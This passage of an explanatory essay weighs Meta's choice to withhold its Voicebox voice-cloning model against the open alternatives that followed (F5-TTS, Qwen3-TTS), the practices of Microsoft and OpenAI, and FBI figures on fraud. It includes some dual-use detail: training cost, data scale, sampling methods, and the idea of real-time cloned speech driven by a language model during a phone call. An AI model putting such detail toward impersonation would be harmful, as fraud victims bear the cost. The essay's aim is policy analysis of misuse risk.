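| April | Muse Spark | Closed | Available in Meta's own apps, with a private preview for selected partners |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open | "Permissive" licence; runs on a personal computer |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not released | Meta had not decided whether to open it |
| October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Meta's most advanced model |
| October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Free for many developers, with commercial limits |

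Muse Spark launched in a private preview, which Fortune (2026) pointed out made it more proprietary than rival companies' paid models, since outside developers could buy access to those. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and The Next Web (2026) took this to mean that the closure was temporary. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. That overlooks Voicebox and Audiobox, but it is a fair description of how Meta had treated its main language models since Llama 2.

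On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg again argued for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*. He proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety", which treats spreading AI widely as a safety measure, and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He also had commercial and national reasons. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Chinese companies led in open-weight models, and Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lower the barriers facing its own developers.

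Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day, under a licence that ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described as "permissive". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg also said an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to check whether releases met them. The senators had asked about such criteria three years earlier.

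On 2 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of its next model, Muse Spark 1.3, although it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. She noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Releasing its strongest models as open source would therefore not exempt Meta from those duties.

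Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed on 15 October, along with the weights for an 816-billion-parameter model. Meta had given this version extra safety training because its weights would be public. It also tested the model under its Scaling Framework, which covers "the most severe risks", and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't list those risks, so it is unclear whether the framework would restrict a small voice-cloning model.

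Other conditions are commercial. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that a company earning more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its business. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse". Lambert, who analyses open models, expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He also thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with added safety training, which would have lowered its score on a widely used index of AI performance by only one point.

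Muse Wonder, which Meta had unveiled a few days earlier, stayed closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would in principle keep its strongest models closed but continue to release somewhat weaker ones, according to Sina's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026). The report gives no reason for this policy, which could equally reflect concern about dangerous capabilities or a wish to sell Meta's best product. Either way, it differs from the reasoning behind Voicebox, a small model that Meta withheld because of one particular thing it could do.

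Meta's open models of 2026 don't appear to generate speech. Muse Spark Open can process audio as well as text, images and video, according to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026), but that doesn't mean it can produce sound. In its announcement, Meta presents the model as a tool for coding and other long tasks and doesn't mention spoken output. In August, Meta's list of models for developers included Muse Voice Transcribe, which evidently turns speech into text, but nothing obviously meant for generating a voice.

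## Voice cloning outside Meta after the decision

Meta still had not released Voicebox in late 2026, but by then anyone could download a model that cloned voices about as well. Whether the decision prevented any harm depends on what people could already do in June 2023 and on how soon other developers caught up.

### Marginal risk in June 2023

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk, the harm added by releasing a model's weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, then establishes how much of it exists without open models and what defences are already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence that releasing the weights would increase the risk, judges how hard the added risk would be to defend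 against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on misuse mostly could not answer these questions. Meta published no such analysis for Voicebox.

In June 2023, a fraudster could already make one convincing clip without Meta's model. ElevenLabs, a start-up, had offered voice cloning online since that January. But a company that runs such a service can see what its customers generate and close their accounts. Downloadable models had no such check, but they were much worse. YourTTS, for example, had scored far below Voicebox in tests by Le and colleagues.

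A Voicebox release would therefore have added good voice cloning that no company monitored. This would have mattered most to people who wanted to leave no records or to clone many voices cheaply. It would probably have added little to the risk of a single fake call to a victim's parents.

### From the paper to open weights

Meta had published its method, and on the day of the announcement a GitHub account named SpeechifyInc created a repository called Meta-voicebox and described it as an implementation of the model. The last change came three days later, on 19 June. Every item on the to-do list was still open, including the training script and zero-shot text-to-speech, so nobody could have cloned a voice with the code. Even complete code would have produced only noise until somebody trained the network on a great deal of speech, because a network's weights start out as random numbers.

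In October 2024, Chen, Niu and colleagues, most of them from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published *F5-TTS*, with code and trained weights for a model closely related to Voicebox. They trained it on the same infilling task, hid the same share of each recording (70 to 100%), and taught it to follow the same kind of straight path from noise to speech. The model has 336 million parameters, compared with Voicebox's 330 million. They also reused Voicebox's method of encoding positions in the audio and its measure of similarity to the original voice.

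F5-TTS follows E2 TTS, Microsoft's simplified version of Voicebox, and doesn't need phones or a duration model. The software pads the letters of the transcript with filler symbols until the text is as long as the spectrogram, and the network learns which sounds belong where. It sets the length of the new speech by comparing the number of characters in the new text with the number in the sample's transcript. If a three-second sample has 45 characters, a new text of 90 characters gets six seconds.

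Chen and colleagues also changed how the software moves from noise ($t=0$) to speech ($t=1$). They take evenly spaced values $u$ between 0 and 1 and shift them with

$$t = u + s\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}u\right) - 1 + u\right)$$

At the default setting, $s=-1$, the formula simplifies to $t = 1-\cos(\pi u/2)$. Halfway through the steps, $t$ is about 0.29, so half the computation goes into the first 29% of the path, where the rough outline of the speech forms. In one comparison, this cut the word error rate from 2.84% to 2.41% and raised similarity from 0.62 to 0.66. The method works on existing flow-matching models without retraining. If Meta had published Voicebox's weights, outsiders could probably have used it to improve the model beyond anything Meta had tested.

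Training took just over a week on eight A100 processors, or at least 1,344 processor-hours. Renting them at a couple of dollars per processor-hour would cost a few thousand dollars, not counting failed attempts. The team used about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech from Emilia, a public dataset.

Chen and colleagues could not run Voicebox, so they copied its scores from earlier papers and tested the downloadable models themselves. The figures in brackets are for real recordings in the same test.

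| Model | Weights | Test clips | Word error rate | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | Withheld | Meta's selection | 1.9% (2.2%) | 0.662 (0.754) |
| Voicebox | Withheld | 40 clips from another study | 2.03% (1.94%) | 0.64 (0.68) |
| CosyVoice | Open | 1,127 clips | 3.59% (2.23%) | 0.66 (0.69) |
| FireRedTTS | Open | 1,127 clips | 2.69% (2.23%) | 0.47 (0.69) |
| F5-TTS | Open | 1,127 clips | 2.42% (2.23%) | 0.66 (0.69) |

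All the clips come from the same collection of read English, but the tests used different selections and different speech recognisers. When Chen and colleagues switched to Meta's type of recogniser and removed punctuation and capitals from the texts, the error rate was 2.16% for F5-TTS and 1.86% for the real recordings. Voicebox was probably a little easier to understand. On similarity, F5-TTS scored within 0.03 of the real recordings, while Voicebox fell short by 0.04 on the 40 clips and by 0.09 on Meta's selection. I would not rank the two models on gaps that small, but they clearly perform at a similar level.

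F5-TTS also works from three-second samples, with an error rate of 4.4% on a set of deliberately awkward sentences. It generated ten seconds of speech in about three seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming.

CosyVoice had already matched F5-TTS on similarity in July 2024, though it garbled more words. On these tests, downloadable models reached roughly Voicebox's level 13 to 16 months after Meta withheld it. The gap may have been shorter in practice, because a fraudster doesn't need the best available clone, and XTTS-v2, another downloadable cloning model, dates from late 2023.

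Chen and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that watermarks and a detection model were "imperative", given the risk of misuse. They released the weights anyway, and their paper describes neither safeguard.

### Open voice cloning in 2026

In January 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, a family of voice-cloning models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the models clone a voice from three seconds of audio in ten languages. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained them on over 5 million hours of speech, more than 80 times what Meta used for the English Voicebox, and reported closer voice matches than ElevenLabs' commercial system in all ten languages.

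For misuse, speed may matter more than a closer voice match. Qwen3-TTS can begin speaking 97 milliseconds after it receives text, and it continues as more text arrives. Voicebox sounded like someone reading aloud, which made it poorly suited to live calls. A model that responds as quickly as Qwen3-TTS could speak one side of a phone call while a person or a language model supplies the words.

Independent tests have produced more mixed results. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with F5-TTS, XTTS-v2 and Chatterbox on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. Qwen3-TTS was the easiest to understand but did worse on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. Listeners' rankings of the models also differed from those based on automatic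 measures, which is a reason to be careful with similarity scores like those in the table above.

A desktop program that appeared in 2026 is also called Voicebox but is unrelated to Meta's model. It clones voices from about three seconds of audio.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI did

Microsoft had made the same choice five months before Meta, when it described VALL-E in January 2023 without releasing it. In June 2024, *VALL-E 2* reported that the next version had reached "human parity" on two standard collections of speech, and suggested that it could help people who had lost their speech to aphasia or motor neurone disease. Microsoft called it purely a research project and had no plans to open it to the public. Chen and colleagues list VALL-E 2 with an error rate of 2.44% and a similarity of 0.643. By those measures, a model of about the same quality was free to download four months after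 the paper appeared.

OpenAI sold speech generated by its Voice Engine model but did not offer customers the model's voice cloning. It had developed Voice Engine in late 2022, before either VALL-E or Voicebox was public. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers from that November. In both, customers could choose only from preset voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors. OpenAI could enforce that limit because it hosted the model itself.

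OpenAI announced Voice Engine's cloning ability in March 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The model needed a 15-second sample, and OpenAI chose "to preview but not widely release this technology at this time". The wording is close to Meta's, but OpenAI gave a fuller explanation. It mentioned the risks in an election year and urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. It also wanted any wide release to include a check that speakers had knowingly added their own voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would not imitate.

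OpenAI let a few partners use the model if they got the speaker's explicit consent, told audiences that the voice was artificial, and did not let individual users create their own voices. It also watermarked the output and monitored how the partners used it. One partner, a hospital group, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour using a video she had made for a school project. Gated access let OpenAI help her without publishing anything that others could misuse, which is the strongest practical argument for choosing it over Meta's complete refusal in June 2023.

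In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to OpenAI's Custom Voices feature, still limited to eligible customers for safety reasons. As of October 2026, OpenAI lets any developer create a new voice from a written description, but customers who want to clone a voice from a recording must apply through its sales team. The speaker must record a fixed sentence of consent, and the software checks that the voice matches the sample. Each organisation can clone at most 20 voices.

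On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. It had removed the code by 5 September. Microsoft explained on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The installation section of its *VibeVoice-TTS* page reads "Disabled due to widespread misuse."

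The withdrawal was only partial. Microsoft disabled its link to the larger version of the model, but a copy of its page from May 2026 still linked to the weights of the smaller one. Other people had saved the code before it disappeared, and an upload of the larger model by someone outside Microsoft was still online in August 2026. The model card on that upload, written by Microsoft Research, lists an inaudible watermark and a log of requests among the safeguards, but neither is much use once people run the model on their own computers.

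Microsoft's release of VibeVoice is the closest available test of what might have happened if Meta had released Voicebox. People misused VibeVoice within days, and Microsoft could not take the model back. But Microsoft didn't describe the misuse or say how much there was. F5-TTS had also been available for ten months by then, so some of the same people might have done the same things with another program.

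Meta, meanwhile, put voice cloning into its own products. In July 2025 it bought PlayAI, a start-up that makes artificial voices. The next month it began offering to dub creators' Reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram, between English and Spanish in an imitation of the creator's voice. This use is much narrower than the one Meta refused to enable in 2023, because the software translates what is already in the video and a user can't type a sentence for somebody else's voice to read.

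### Voice-cloning fraud

KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported that in 2025 the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year.

Only a small part of the $893 million is clearly due to cloned voices. The FBI attributes just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-assisted payment fraud, in which criminals may clone an executive's voice or use a chatbot to write the emails. The largest category, at $632 million, is investment fraud. It includes fake videos and voices of celebrities and thousands of chatbot conversations, which the FBI doesn't count separately.

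These totals are probably too low, because many victims don't realise that criminals used AI. Some complaints could also blame AI wrongly, since a frightened parent on a bad line can't easily tell a cloned voice from a human impostor. The FBI didn't record AI complaints in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't show whether losses rose as open models improved.

The FBI's account of AI crime doesn't identify the programs that criminals used, which victims would rarely know. The figures can show that voice cloning does harm, but not how much of that harm comes from downloadable models, so they can't be used to estimate how much harm Meta avoided by withholding Voicebox.

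### Costs and benefits of withholding

Meta's decision only delayed open voice cloning, and its own paper helped to end the delay. But CosyVoice reached a similar level slightly earlier with a largely different design, so open models of this quality would probably have arrived in 2024 even if Meta had published nothing.

A delay of 13 to 16 months could still have been useful if people had used it to prepare. Meta developed AudioSeal in that time, though newer audio codecs can erase its watermark. OpenAI was still urging banks to give up voice verification in March 2024, nine months into the delay, which suggests some had been slow. The delay's benefit depended on institutions that Meta didn't control, and Meta offered them no plan or deadline.

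Withholding Voicebox also kept Meta from being directly responsible for what people might have done with it. A company that expects people to use its product for fraud has some duty not to supply it, even if they can get a similar one elsewhere. That duty is a good reason to withhold the model, but it doesn't show that doing so reduced the number of victims.

The claim that Meta set a norm is weaker. When Meta announced its decision, Microsoft had already withheld VALL-E and OpenAI was keeping Voice Engine's cloning private. For a while, three large American companies all withheld voice cloning. The practice didn't extend to universities or Chinese companies, and Microsoft itself departed from it by releasing VibeVoice.

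Despite these benefits, withholding a model makes research harder. Meta's own team had already faced this problem when Le and colleagues had to leave the unreleased VALL-E out of their listening tests. Chen and colleagues then faced it with Voicebox, because they could only have listeners compare F5-TTS with models they could run. They couldn't even repeat Meta's automatic tests exactly, because earlier teams had not released the lists of voice samples they used. Withholding models also hinders safety research. Baroudi and colleagues could test fake-speech detection software against four cloning models because all four were available to them.

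Meta could have avoided part of this problem without releasing the model. Chen and colleagues published a list of their 1,127 test clips so that others could make fair comparisons, and urged developers who keep their weights private to release the audio from their listening tests. A few hundred Voicebox clips of volunteers reading audiobooks would have given other researchers something to compare against but been of little use to a fraudster.
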